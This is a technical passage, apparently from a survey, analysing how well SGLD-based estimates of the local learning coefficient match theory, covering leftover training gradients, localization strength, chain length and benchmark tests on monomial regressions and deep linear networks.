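There is less evidence for large networks. Lau and colleagues saw no adverse effect from using trained weights in deep linear networks, but they generated the labels without noise. The true weights then minimize L_n as well as L, so the test could not have revealed any harm from using the data twice. If a network memorizes noisy labels and this lowers its training loss by 0.1 relative to w_0, then with 50,000 examples nL_n(w_0) and nL_n(ŵ) differ by 5000, and the choice of reference changes the estimate by 462. This change still vanishes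 as n grows with the network held fixed, but the example is far from that limit.

### A gradient left over from training

The χ² term at w_0 arises because the gradient of L_n is not zero there. When training stops early, the same error can be much larger. Let x be the displacement from the trained weights along one direction, and suppose that the empirical loss, apart from a constant, is

L = gx + hx²/2

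with slope g and curvature h. If the localization is weak, the tempered posterior is a Gaussian with mean −g/h and variance 1/(nβh). The average loss under it is 1/(2nβ) − g²/(2h), while the loss at x = 0 is 0. Therefore

λ̂ = 1/2 − nβg²/(2h)

With h = 1, g = 0.02 and nβ = 8686 (its value for 10⁵ examples), this is about −1.24. The problem gets worse with more data because nβ grows, and at 10⁶ examples the same slope gives −14.0.

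The quantity g²/(2h) is the loss that further training in this direction would have removed. The result holds beyond the quadratic case. If the draws settle around a nearby minimum w_min, then

λ̂(w) = λ̂(w_min) − nβ[L_n(w) − L_n(w_min)]

because changing the reference does not change the draws. For a classifier there is a simple limit on this error. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the excess loss is at most L_n(w), and the estimate is too low by at most nβL_n(w). For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where nβ is 4621, a training loss of 0.0001 limits the error to 0.5, but a loss of 0.02 allows an error of up to 92. The limit is of little use for language models, whose loss stays well above zero even at the optimum.

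This matters for one of the main findings about ResNet18. Lau and colleagues found lower estimates with higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum, and interpreted this as a preference for simpler networks. Noisier training could also leave the loss further above its minimum, which would lower λ̂ without any change in degeneracy. The limit largely rules out this explanation at the end of training, since the training loss had fallen to zero in most runs, but it doesn't rule it out for earlier checkpoints.

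### Negative estimates

A negative estimate can mean that the weights are not near a minimum, or that the sampler has moved to a distant region of lower loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* describes the problem as the sampler training the model, and associates it with weak localization, high nβ and small steps. Its experiments use nβ = 1000. With that value, the slope in the example above gives 0.3 instead of −1.24.

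Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ, but these risk exploring too little of the basin or letting the Gaussian term overwhelm the loss. In the one-dimensional example, raising γ only shrinks the negative estimate towards zero. Raising γ helps more when the leftover gradient lies in flat directions. For example, suppose ten directions have h = 1 and no slope, and an eleventh has h = 0.001 and g = 0.001, again with nβ = 8686. The coefficient at the minimum is 5.5. Raising γ from a negligible value to 100 increases the estimate from 1.16 to 4.32, because the Gaussian term restrains the sampler mainly in the flat direction.

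In the ResNet experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand. They report that these were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. But the error that makes some estimates negative can also affect the positive ones that remain. If the coefficient is 150 and the excess loss is 0.01, the estimate is 104, which is too low but still positive.

### Losses other than the training loss

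A network can also have a leftover gradient because training minimized a different function from the one used in sampling. Lau and colleagues trained some ResNets with a penalty α‖w‖² but left the penalty out when sampling. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the cross-entropy has a nonzero gradient, −2αw. They found lower estimates with stronger penalties, and part of that decline may come from this gradient.

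The reinforcement-learning experiments deliberately change the loss between training and measurement. An agent has to reach a goal in a grid, and the goal is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and anywhere in the grid with probability α. The authors measure a trained agent using values of α or the discount factor that differ from those used in training. They still require the agent to be at a local minimum of the loss that the estimator uses. They argue that an optimal agent meets this requirement because the set of optimal policies is the same for all values of both settings strictly between 0 and 1. They extend the argument to the suboptimal policies at which training pauses, but this is less secure because changing the settings can stop an unchanged policy from being a local minimum.

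They also measured agents with α = 0, so that the goal was always in the corner. Two of the successive policies then have zero regret, so regret does not distinguish them. The estimates often spiked or changed slope when the agent moved from one policy to the other, although they varied much more than estimates on the training distribution.

When language data are altered, there is rarely a guarantee that the minimum stays in the same place. *Patterning* (2026) reports an attempt to raise the coefficients of chosen solutions by altering the data, tested on 15 trained models. One altered distribution raised the estimates for the intended solution and left those for the other almost unchanged. The second was meant to raise the estimates for the other solution, but it lowered the estimates for all the models. Either a nonzero gradient on the altered data or a real increase in degeneracy would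 lower the estimates, and the estimates alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

Another remedy is to replace the loss with a function that the trained weights minimize by construction. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures local volume using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained network's outputs and those of its neighbours. This divergence is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so its gradient there is zero at any stage of training. However, the resulting volume is a different quantity from the one defined by the loss. In the model on a circle, for example, the exponent is 1/2 for the divergence and 0 for the loss.

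### Estimates during training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues applied the estimator at checkpoints throughout the training of two transformers, a language model with about 3 million parameters and a model that learned linear regression from examples in its input. They acknowledge that the coefficient is defined only at local minima, but cite earlier work in which the estimator recovered the coefficient of a nearby minimum or gave reliable results during training. They also report that their own estimates were stable once γ was large enough. Stability is weak evidence of accuracy here, because an estimate of 1/2 − nβg²/(2h) is as repeatable as one of 1/2.

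*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* proves, under assumptions about the network's gradients, that the estimates are insensitive to sufficiently weak patterns in the data. A checkpoint that has not learned those patterns is not a minimum of L, but it may be a minimum for a simplified distribution that lacks them. In that case, the estimate describes the simplified distribution. The leftover-gradient formula is consistent with this, because an excess loss far below 1/(nβ) changes the estimate by much less than 1. The argument is less convincing for a checkpoint at which the loss is still falling quickly.

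*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also includes estimates from throughout training, and interprets them as an effective parameter count that allows for degeneracy. This interpretation fails wherever the excess loss is large, because a direction can then contribute a negative amount, such as −1.24, which can't be a fraction of a parameter.

Hoogland and colleagues rely more on the shape of the curve than on its values. They smooth the estimates, differentiate them with respect to the logarithm of training time, and treat plateaus as boundaries between stages. Most stages coincided with changes they could observe independently. The language model first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer common phrases, and later formed induction heads. Hessian statistics did not show such clear boundaries in the regression model.

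The weights are also most likely to be near a minimum during plateaus. Between plateaus, a rising estimate may mean that the nearby minimum has changed, or only that the weights have moved closer to the same minimum in loss. For example, if the nearby minimum has a coefficient of 50 throughout and nβ is 1000, a fall in excess loss from 0.01 to 0 raises the estimate from 40 to 50. Training a checkpoint a little longer at a small learning rate would help to distinguish the two cases. If the estimate rises by nβ times the fall in loss, the minimum has probably not changed.

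If excess loss explained the whole curve, the estimate would be a linear function of the loss. In the reinforcement-learning study, a test on 23 training runs rejected a linear relation between the estimate and regret (p ≈ 0.0001). The average estimates were about 28, 126 and 329 in three successive phases. Estimates also declined during the last phase while regret hardly changed, which excess loss cannot explain. Mid-training estimates can therefore reveal changes that the loss does not show, even when they are not learning coefficients. So far, researchers have mostly matched such changes to known events after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that nobody has yet used the estimates to predict a transition before it happened.

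## What the Gaussian term makes the estimator measure (2024 to 2026)

Even at an exact minimum, λ̂ need not equal the local learning coefficient, because the Gaussian factor pulls the samples towards w* without confining them. In Lau and colleagues' derivation, sampling estimates λ̃(w*), the coefficient of log n in the Gaussian-weighted free energy F_n(w*, γ). They only conjecture that λ̃(w*) equals λ(w*).

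The conjecture cannot hold for every choice of γ. A fixed γ is too weak in the limit of large n, while a γ that grows as fast as nβ keeps the estimator from measuring part of the geometry it should measure.

### A Gaussian of fixed width

If γ stays fixed as n grows, the Gaussian factor is an ordinary prior density that is positive everywhere. It changes only the constant term of the free energy, so the limit of λ̂ does not depend on γ. If w* is a global minimum, λ̂ tends to the global coefficient, the smallest local coefficient over all optimal parameters. If the population loss is lower by Δ somewhere else, the posterior eventually moves there, and λ̂ falls towards minus infinity roughly as −nβΔ.

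Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, proves a theorem of this kind for an economic question: which of several equally good explanations does a Bayesian come to believe? For a compact parameter space and a smooth, positive prior, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest local learning coefficient. Jin's running example has two parameters between 0 and 1, a worker's ability q and her circumstances c, and the loss gap

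K = ½q² [(c − d)² + (q − c)²]

where d is a constant between 0 and 1. The gap is zero on the line q = 0, where the worker has no ability, and at the isolated point q = c = d, where bad circumstances exactly cancel out her ability. The coefficient is 1/2 on the line and 1 at the point, so the worker comes to blame her ability.

The same example shows how a fixed γ affects the estimator. Suppose that d = 1/2, so the line is 0.5 away from the isolated point. To estimate the coefficient at that point, we centre a Gaussian there with γ = 1, which multiplies the density at the line's nearest point by 0.88. To leading order, and ignoring sampling noise, the line holds more of the tempered posterior than the point once nβ exceeds about 150, which takes roughly a thousand examples. With 10⁵ examples, nβ is 8686, the line holds 88 per cent, and λ̂ is 0.56 instead of 1.

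*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* also notes that the limit does not depend on the Gaussian's width, and that for any given nβ, a narrow enough Gaussian keeps all the samples in a chosen neighbourhood with high probability. This is correct, but it does not settle the conjecture, because an extremely narrow Gaussian keeps the samples so close to w* that the loss hardly rises, and λ̂ goes to 0 whatever the coefficient is. The conjecture requires a γ strong enough to keep the samples near w* but weak enough for the loss to determine how they spread there.

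### How strong the Gaussian has to be

Suppose that w* competes with another minimum w′ at distance r. Let w′ have coefficient λ′ and a population loss lower than that of w* by Δ, which may be zero. Apart from constants and powers of log(nβ), the tempered posterior gives the two minima the weights

near w*: exp(−nβL(w*)) (nβ)^(−λ)

near w′: exp(−nβL(w′)) (nβ)^(−λ′) exp(−γr²/2)

The powers of nβ are the low-loss volumes, as in the free-energy calculation. Comparing the two weights shows that w* keeps most of the posterior if

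γr²/2 > nβΔ + (λ − λ′) log(nβ)

This condition is heuristic. It ignores sampling noise, treats w′ as lying at a single distance from w*, and assumes the sampler reaches equilibrium.

When the two losses are equal, only the logarithmic term remains, so a more degenerate minimum at distance r dominates the posterior unless γr²/2 exceeds (λ − λ′) log(nβ). In Jin's example, λ − λ′ is 1/2 and r is 1/2, so with 10⁵ examples γ has to exceed about 36. In a fuller calculation at γ = 36, roughly 6 per cent of the posterior remains on the line and λ̂ ≈ 0.95, close to the correct value of 1.

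As n grows, γ can offset the effect of a more degenerate minimum at distance r by growing in proportion to log n, with a constant above 2(λ − λ′)/r². If γ grows faster than log n, for example as (log n)², it is eventually large enough for every such minimum at a fixed distance. But the required γ depends heavily on r. In the tanh network, consider a point with coefficient 1 when the origin has coefficient 2/3. With 10⁵ examples, γ must exceed 6 if the origin is at distance 1, and 600 if it is at distance 0.1.

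A minimum with a lower loss is harder to exclude. At equilibrium the samples move to it unless γr²/2 exceeds nβΔ, so γ has to grow in proportion to nβ to keep them near w*. For example, if the two minima have equal coefficients, Δ is 0.001, r is 10 and γ is 1, the Gaussian penalty γr²/2 is 50. With 10⁵ examples nβΔ is 8.7, and the samples stay near w*. With a million examples nβΔ is 72, so at equilibrium they move to w′, and the estimate is about 72 below the coefficient. When w′ has the lower loss, even a small fraction p of samples near it matters, because the estimate falls by p times nβΔ.

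The free energy F_n(w*, γ) needs a stronger Gaussian than the estimator does, because its likelihood is not tempered. Its condition contains nΔ in place of nβΔ. In the example with n = 10⁵, nΔ is 100, which exceeds the penalty of 50. The integral that defines F_n(w*, γ) therefore comes mostly from w′, while the tempered posterior stays near w*. The local WBIC then approximates F_n(w*, γ) poorly, so the derivation of the estimator from this free energy fails, but λ̂ can still describe w* correctly.

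### What a strong Gaussian hides

The price of a large γ is easiest to calculate for a quadratic loss with curvatures h_1, …, h_d. In a direction with curvature h, the localized tempered posterior has precision nβh + γ, so the squared displacement averages 1/(nβh + γ). Multiplying this by nβh/2 gives the direction's contribution to λ̂, and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ)

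A direction contributes close to 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature h is far above γ/(nβ), close to 0 if h is far below it, and 1/4 if the two are equal. The estimate is therefore half of a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/(nβ).

David MacKay introduced a sum of the same form in the early 1990s as the effective number of parameters in a Bayesian model. His sum has the precision of the prior in place of γ and uses the curvatures of the untempered log likelihood.

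Take four directions with curvatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁶ and 10⁵ examples. All four curvatures are positive, so the true coefficient is 2.

| Curvature h | Contribution at γ = 1 | Contribution at γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| 10⁻² | 0.494 | 0.232 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.232 | 0.004 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| Total | 1.23 | 0.73 |

The Gaussian term can also reverse the estimated order of two minima. Suppose one minimum has two directions of curvature 10⁻⁴, so its coefficient is 1, and another has one direction of curvature 1 and one exactly flat direction, so its coefficient is 1/2. At γ = 1, the estimates are 0.46 for the first minimum and 0.50 for the second. At γ = 100, they are 0.009 and 0.494. The 2023 claim that the estimator ranks minima correctly therefore also needs a condition on γ.

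For a fixed quadratic loss, the shortfall disappears as n grows, provided that γ grows more slowly than nβ. This leaves ample room to exclude a more degenerate minimum of equal loss, since a γ of order (log n)² is enough for that. It leaves no room to exclude a minimum of lower loss, which requires γ = c·nβ for some constant c of at least 2Δ/r². Each direction then contributes

½ · h/(h + c)

however large n is. With Δ = 0.001 and r = 10, c has to be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵. At that value, a direction of curvature 0.01 still contributes 0.499, but one of curvature 10⁻⁴ contributes 0.417. A direction in which the loss rises like the fourth power of the distance should contribute 1/4, but its contribution goes to 0.

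### Losses that are not quadratic

The Gaussian term distorts the estimate more along degenerate directions than along quadratic ones. The distortion has an exact expression if the loss gap is homogeneous of degree k around w*, meaning that moving t times as far from w* in any direction multiplies the gap by t^k. For example, the gap w_1²w_2⁴ has degree 6, and the gap of an N-layer linear network whose true map is zero has degree 2N around the point where all weights are zero.

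Write v = w − w* and let G(v) be the gap. The localized tempered posterior, with the gap in place of the empirical loss difference, is proportional to exp(−U(v)), where

U(v) = nβG(v) + γ‖v‖²/2

Integration by parts shows that the mean of v·∇U(v) is d, the number of parameters. For a homogeneous gap, v·∇G(v) = kG(v), so

k·nβE[G(v)] + γE‖v‖² = d

Since nβE[G(v)] is the estimate, this gives

λ̂ = d/k − (γ/k) E‖w − w*‖²

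The identity holds at every value of nβ and γ, and for k = 2 it reduces to the soft count. If the low-loss region shrinks to a point as n grows, the mean squared distance goes to 0 and λ̂ tends to d/k. For example, λ̂ tends to 2/8 = 1/4 for the gap r⁸ in two dimensions.

If the low-loss region extends far from w* in some directions, the distance term γE‖w − w*‖² does not vanish as n grows with γ fixed. For w_1²w_2⁴, d/k is 1/3, but the local learning coefficient is 1/4. The posterior stays spread out along the w_1 axis, and the distance term tends to 1/2. The identity then gives (2 − 1/2)/6 = 1/4. For a quadratic loss, an exactly flat direction adds 1 to the distance term, which removes the 1/2 that the direction would otherwise contribute to the estimate.

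The identity can also be used to check the sampler. For a homogeneous loss, the distances of the draws from w* give a second estimate of the same quantity without using the recorded losses. If the two estimates disagree, the chain has not reached equilibrium, or its step size has distorted the distribution.

Rescaling the coordinates by √γ shows that, for a homogeneous gap of degree k, λ̂ depends on nβ and γ only through the ratio nβ/γ^(k/2). Raising γ from 1 to 100 therefore has the same effect as dividing nβ by 100 for a quadratic loss, and by a million for w_1²w_2⁴. With 10⁵ examples, this increase lowers the estimate from 0.500 to 0.494 for a single quadratic direction of curvature 1, and from 0.235 to 0.017 for w_1²w_2⁴.

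The estimate therefore converges to the coefficient only if γ grows more slowly than (nβ)^(2/k). A γ of order (log n)² satisfies this for every k. These calculations suggest that, at a global minimum, λ̂ converges to λ(w*) if γ grows faster than log n but more slowly than any positive power of n. They also suggest that, at a local minimum that is not global, no single growth rate works for every loss. A proof would have to control the sampling noise and cover losses that are not homogeneous.

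### The two-region experiment again

In the original 2023 paper, Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on the two-parameter model whose gap K is proportional to (w_1 − 1)² (w_1² + w_2²)⁴. The true coefficient is 1/2 on the line w_1 = 1 and 1/4 at the origin. They estimated it at the point (1, 0.3) on the line and at the origin, using 1000 generated examples with noise of variance 1/4, γ = 0.2, and 5000 steps of full-batch SGLD with step size 10⁻⁴. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates at each point clustered around the correct coefficient, and their average was correctly lower at the origin.

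The Gaussian cannot explain this success. Its standard deviation in each coordinate is 1/√0.2, or 2.2, while the two points are 1.04 apart. Its penalty γr²/2 is 0.11, but the heuristic condition requires more than 1.2 for the point on the line. Numerical integration, with the population loss in place of the empirical loss, shows that more than 80 per cent of the tempered posterior's weight lies near the origin, whichever point the Gaussian is centred on. The equilibrium estimate is about 0.3 with either centre.

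The samples stayed local because the chains were short. In 5000 steps, the added noise alone spreads a coordinate by √(5000 × 10⁻⁴), or 0.71. To reach the origin, a chain that starts on the line must also cross a ridge where nβK reaches about 1.9. Most chains evidently ended before the two regions had mixed. In this experiment, much longer chains at the same γ would have erased the difference between the two estimates, although Lau and colleagues advise that running too many steps wastes time without reducing accuracy.

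A much larger γ would not have solved the problem either. At γ = 100, the Gaussian is narrow enough to separate the regions, and the estimate at (1, 0.3) is about 0.45. But at the origin, the gap rises so slowly that it stays close to zero within the Gaussian's width, and the estimate is 0.001 instead of 0.25.

A short chain also localizes the samples in large networks. Ignoring minibatch noise, after T steps of size ε from w* the variance of the samples in a direction with curvature h is

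(1 − exp(−PεT))/P, with P = nβh + γ

While PεT is small, the chain's variance is close to εT, and neither the loss nor the Gaussian term has had much effect. The chain length therefore limits the variance roughly as a Gaussian term with precision 1/(εT) would.

In one of the ResNet18 experiments, each chain had 3000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, so 1/(εT) was about 1700, much larger than γ = 1. With nβ = 4621, the variance comes near equilibrium by the end of the chain only in directions with a curvature of about 0.36 or more. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. If all directions were flat, the added noise would move the samples about 80 from w* by the end of the chain, while the Gaussian would eventually let them spread to about 3300. The samples therefore stayed near the trained weights almost entirely because of the chain length and step size.

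The 2023 experiment on handwritten digits shows both effects. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million weights on the 60,000 images of MNIST, and their main estimates used γ = 100 and chains of 400 steps of size 10⁻⁵. With these settings, 1/(εT) is 250, so the chain length again restricted the samples more than the Gaussian did. They also varied γ from 10 to 1000 and the chain length from 100 to 1000 steps, and found that a large γ lowered the estimates much as a short chain did.

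That experiment compared ordinary SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimizer that tries to minimize F_n(w*, γ) directly. As Lau and colleagues expected, the estimates were lower for entropy-SGD, and this order was fairly robust to both settings. The comparison supports ranking the two optimizers under the same localization, but it does not establish that either estimate equals λ(w*). For practical use, Lau and colleagues later recommended keeping γ between 1 and 10, and taking smaller steps over a longer chain if a chain moves to lower loss or diverges.

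### A neighbourhood with a hard edge

The rigorous alternative to the Gaussian is to restrict the posterior to a neighbourhood U of w* and give no weight to anything outside. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves that this works for regret. Let w* be a local minimum of the population regret, let U be a sufficiently small neighbourhood of it, and let E_U be the mean under the tempered posterior restricted to U. If β goes to 0 and nβ goes to infinity, then

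nβ (E_U[G_n(w)] − G_n(w*)) → λ(U) in probability

where G_n is the empirical regret and λ(U) is the volume exponent of the regret gap on U.

The proof adapts Watanabe's argument for WBIC to data that come from several policies. It requires that the parameter space be compact, that the policies be analytic, and that no trajectory have a return higher than the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments satisfy this last condition if the model contains an optimal policy. At a local minimum that is not global, the proof also requires a version of relatively finite variance, which the paper notes must be checked in each case.

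At an optimal policy, the theorem holds even if β does not go to 0. Under these conditions, the regret of each trajectory is non-negative, so the average regret can be zero only if every trajectory the policy produces has zero regret. Near the optimum, the sampling noise therefore vanishes as fast as the regret does, rather than as fast as its square root. The noise is larger in ordinary regression, which is why the estimate measured from the true minimum fails there at β = 1.

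The paper treats supervised learning only as an example. For a realizable truth, it replaces one step of the proof with a theorem of Watanabe's and says that the rest carries over, without working through the changes in detail. The paper's theorem also does not exactly cover its experiments, because they use ReLU networks, which are not analytic, and a Gaussian in place of the hard edge.

The limit is λ(U), which equals λ(w*) only if U is small enough. If no parameter in U has a lower loss than w*, λ(U) is the smallest local coefficient among the minima in U with the same loss as w*. As U grows, λ(U) either stays the same or falls in steps. In Jin's example with d = 1/2, a disc around the isolated point has λ(U) = 1 while its radius is below 1/2, and λ(U) = 1/2 once it crosses the line. In the two-region model, a disc around (1, 0.3) has λ(U) = 1/2 until it includes the origin, and 1/4 after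 that. A disc around the origin has λ(U) = 1/4 at every radius, because the line it eventually includes is less degenerate.

If U contains a parameter with a lower loss than w*, the theorem no longer applies, and the scaled gap again falls towards minus infinity. But a fixed hard edge can exclude such a parameter at every n, whereas the Gaussian has to tighten as the data set grows. The hard edge can therefore recover λ(w*) at a local minimum that is not global.

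A neighbourhood that is small enough for the theorem can still be too small for the amount of data. In the two-region model, with 1000 examples and a disc of radius 0.5 around the origin, the low-loss region is about as wide as the disc, and the restricted estimate is about 0.15. The estimate approaches 1/4 only as more data shrink the low-loss region to well within the disc.

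## Tests where the true coefficient is known (2023 to 2026)

Researchers can check the estimator only on models simple enough that they can derive the true coefficient algebraically. They began in 2023 with two-parameter regressions, and by 2024 they were testing linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Most estimates were close to the true value. The largest relative errors occurred at highly degenerate minima, which linear networks represent poorly.

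### Monomial regressions

In the 2023 paper that contains the two-region experiment, Lau and colleagues also fitted the model

y = w_1^(k_1) w_2^(k_2) x + noise

to data whose true slope was zero. The noise had variance 1/4, so the loss gap is 2w_1^(2k_1) w_2^(2k_2), and the coefficient at the origin is 1/(2k), where k is the larger exponent. They generated 1000 examples, put a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between −5 and 5, and repeated each test ten times. They ran SGLD for 10,000 full-batch steps at two step sizes ε, and compared it with a more exact Markov chain sampler.

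| Slope | True λ | Expected at n = 1000 | Exact sampler | SGLD, ε = 0.0001 | SGLD, ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1w_2³ | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| w_1w_2² | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| w_1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| w_2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| w_1w_2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Every average is too low, even with the exact sampler, but the theory predicts most of this shortfall. Lau and colleagues measured the loss from the true parameter, so Imai's bias βν applies. For a slope of w_1 alone, ν is 1/2 and β is 0.145, which lowers the expected estimate from 0.50 to 0.43. For w_1w_2, the multiplicity is 2, which lowers the noise-free mean to 0.43, and the bias lowers it by about another 0.06. The expected values in the table include both effects, using Lau and colleagues' estimates of ν for the three products. The exact sampler's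 averages agree with these expected values to within about two standard errors.

SGLD has a further error for w_1w_2², where it returned 0.10 and 0.14 but the exact sampler returned 0.19, probably because the SGLD chains were too short. In 10,000 steps of size 0.0001, the added noise spreads a flat coordinate by only 1, while the low-loss region extends along the axes to the edge of the square. The larger step size gave a slightly higher estimate in all five tests, as expected if the chains were too short, but the differences are within the noise of the estimates.

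The error affects ranking as well as accuracy. At the smaller step size, the estimates averaged 0.10 for both w_1w_2³ and w_1w_2², whose true coefficients are 0.17 and 0.25.

Lau and colleagues ran seven more tests with priors that vanish at the origin, which can raise the coefficient. The true coefficients ranged from 0.17 to 1, and the SGLD averages at the larger step size were within about 16 per cent of them.

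Full-batch tests cannot reveal errors from minibatches. Furman and Lau therefore compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm on a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units. The two samplers agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that SGLD's approximations caused little error, but nobody knows the network's true coefficient. Both samplers also took Langevin steps with the same step size, so they could have missed the same part of the basin.

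### Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by M weight matrices in turn, f(x) = W_M ⋯ W_1 x. It can represent only linear functions, but many different sets of matrices have the same product, so its loss has degenerate minima. Aoyagi's 2024 formula gives the learning coefficient of these networks at any depth, which made them the largest and deepest networks with known coefficients and the main test of the estimator.

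The formula depends only on the layer widths H_0, …, H_M and the rank r of the true input-output map. Let Δ_j = H_j − r be the excess width of layer j. The formula uses a set Σ of the ℓ + 1 layers with the smallest excess widths. If D is the sum of the excess widths in Σ, the set has to satisfy these conditions:

- every layer outside Σ has a larger excess width than every layer in Σ;
- D is at least ℓ times the largest excess width in Σ;
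- D is less than ℓ times the smallest excess width outside Σ.

Then

λ = ½[r(H_0 + H_M) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)D²/(4ℓ) + ½ Σ_(i<j) Δ_iΔ_j

where a = D − ℓ(⌈D/ℓ⌉ − 1), the brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number, and the last sum runs over pairs of layers in Σ.

For three 6 × 6 matrices whose true product has rank 3, all four layers have an excess width of 3, so they all belong to Σ, with ℓ = 3, D = 12 and a = 3. The four terms are 13.5, 0, −24 and 27, which sum to λ = 16.5, compared with 54 for half the parameter count. With two matrices, the formula gives 17, the value in Watanabe's reduced-rank test, and with one matrix it gives 18, the regular value. Adding a second and third matrix therefore lowers λ even though it adds parameters, but further 6 × 6 matrices leave λ at 16.5.

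The formula for λ does not include the widths of very wide layers. With a hidden layer of 1000 units instead of 6, the two-matrix network has 12,000 parameters, but λ is only 18.

### The deep linear network experiments

Lau and colleagues generated networks with random depths, widths and weights, and reduced the rank of each matrix with probability one half. They drew the inputs uniformly between −10 and 10 and computed the outputs from the true weights. The sampler used minibatches of 500 and γ = 1, and they averaged the loss over the last 10 per cent of each chain.

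| Approximate parameters | Layers | Step size | Steps | Examples n | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

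The estimates followed Aoyagi's values across the whole range of sizes, both at the true weights and at weights found by 50,000 steps of SGD. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors for each size range but do not summarize them in a single number. An error of 20 per cent is hard to see on the logarithmic axes of their main plot, but they also provide linear plots.

Some chains diverged, and the plots omit those runs. There are fewer networks at the largest size partly because computing resources were limited, so the failure rate cannot be inferred from their number. In some of the remaining runs, the average acceptance probability was low, which Lau and colleagues interpret as a sign of instability.

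The result is strong evidence that the method can work in very high dimensions. An estimator that just counted parameters would fail badly, because depth and width can add parameters without raising λ. But the test was easier than a typical application in several ways.

The truth was realizable by construction. The outputs contained no noise, which removes both the random error from the data and the bias βν. The monomial regressions included noise, and the bias was visible in them.

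The experiments also provide little evidence about how to choose γ. For the two largest sizes, the product of step size and chain length is 0.001. The short chain therefore restricted the samples about as much as a Gaussian term with γ = 1000 would, so the γ of 1 that was actually used had almost no effect.

Lau and colleagues chose the step size and chain length separately for each size range, following their own recommendations. They say these recommendations come largely from experience with deep linear networks, the same models they used for the test. Good results on these networks therefore do not guarantee that the recommendations will work for a transformer.

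Finally, Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, while the experiments estimated the local coefficient at one random optimum. The local coefficient can be higher, so an estimate that matches the formula could still be too low. Lau and colleagues did not expect the two coefficients to differ much but said that they did not know. In the two-matrix example, the global coefficient is 17. If W_2 is invertible and W_1 has rank 3, small changes in W_1 alone can change the product in all 36 possible directions, so the local coefficient is 36/2 = 18. For wide, deep networks whose true map has a very low rank, the local coefficient at some optima is almost twice the global one.

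### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity in a benchmark first published in 2025 and later revised. They calculated the local coefficient from the ranks of the individual matrices and of all products of consecutive matrices, using results by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi. For arbitrary optima, this requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited them to networks with about 10,000 parameters. For larger networks, with up to about 100 million parameters, they constructed "special" optima, where the local coefficient equals Aoyagi's global value.

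In a comparison of five samplers, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning represented the local geometry best. This version divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size and adjusts the noise to match, so weights with steep gradients get smaller step sizes than weights with shallow ones.

Ordinary SGLD has to use the same step size for every weight. In a direction where the tempered posterior has precision P, the chain diverges if εP exceeds 4. If the precisions differ by a factor of 100,000, the flattest direction then needs at least 25,000 steps to get most of the way to equilibrium. Large steps also cause an error before the chain diverges. With exact gradients, a quadratic direction contributes

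½ / (1 − εP/4)

to the estimate instead of 1/2, which is a third too high at εP = 1. Steep directions can therefore push the estimate up while unexplored flat directions pull it down.

These opposing errors may explain why Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the average error of ordinary SGLD was close to zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ordered pairs of networks correctly more often. An adaptive sampler based on the Adam optimizer had similar advantages, but its accuracy declined gradually when the step size was too large. The RMSProp version failed abruptly, with estimates far above the theoretical maximum of d/2, so a user would notice the problem.

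The errors also depended on how degenerate the optimum was. Ordinary SGLD consistently underestimated the coefficient at special optima but was accurate at less degenerate, "generic" ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated the coefficient at generic optima, though with less variance than ordinary SGLD. Such errors can distort comparisons between minima; ordinary SGLD, for example, would exaggerate the difference between a generic optimum and a special one.

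Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested the samplers on attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on text. Estimates from RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD followed a consistent course over training, but those from ordinary SGLD did not. Since the true coefficients are unknown, this is evidence of stability, not accuracy.

### Exact values for more degenerate minima

Deep linear networks lack much of the degeneracy possible in other models. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, the coefficient of a deep linear network always equals half the local codimension, which is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the nearby set of optimal weights. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on the coefficient. For the gap w_1²w_2⁴, for example, the optimal set is two lines in a plane, so half the codimension is 1/2, but λ is 1/4.

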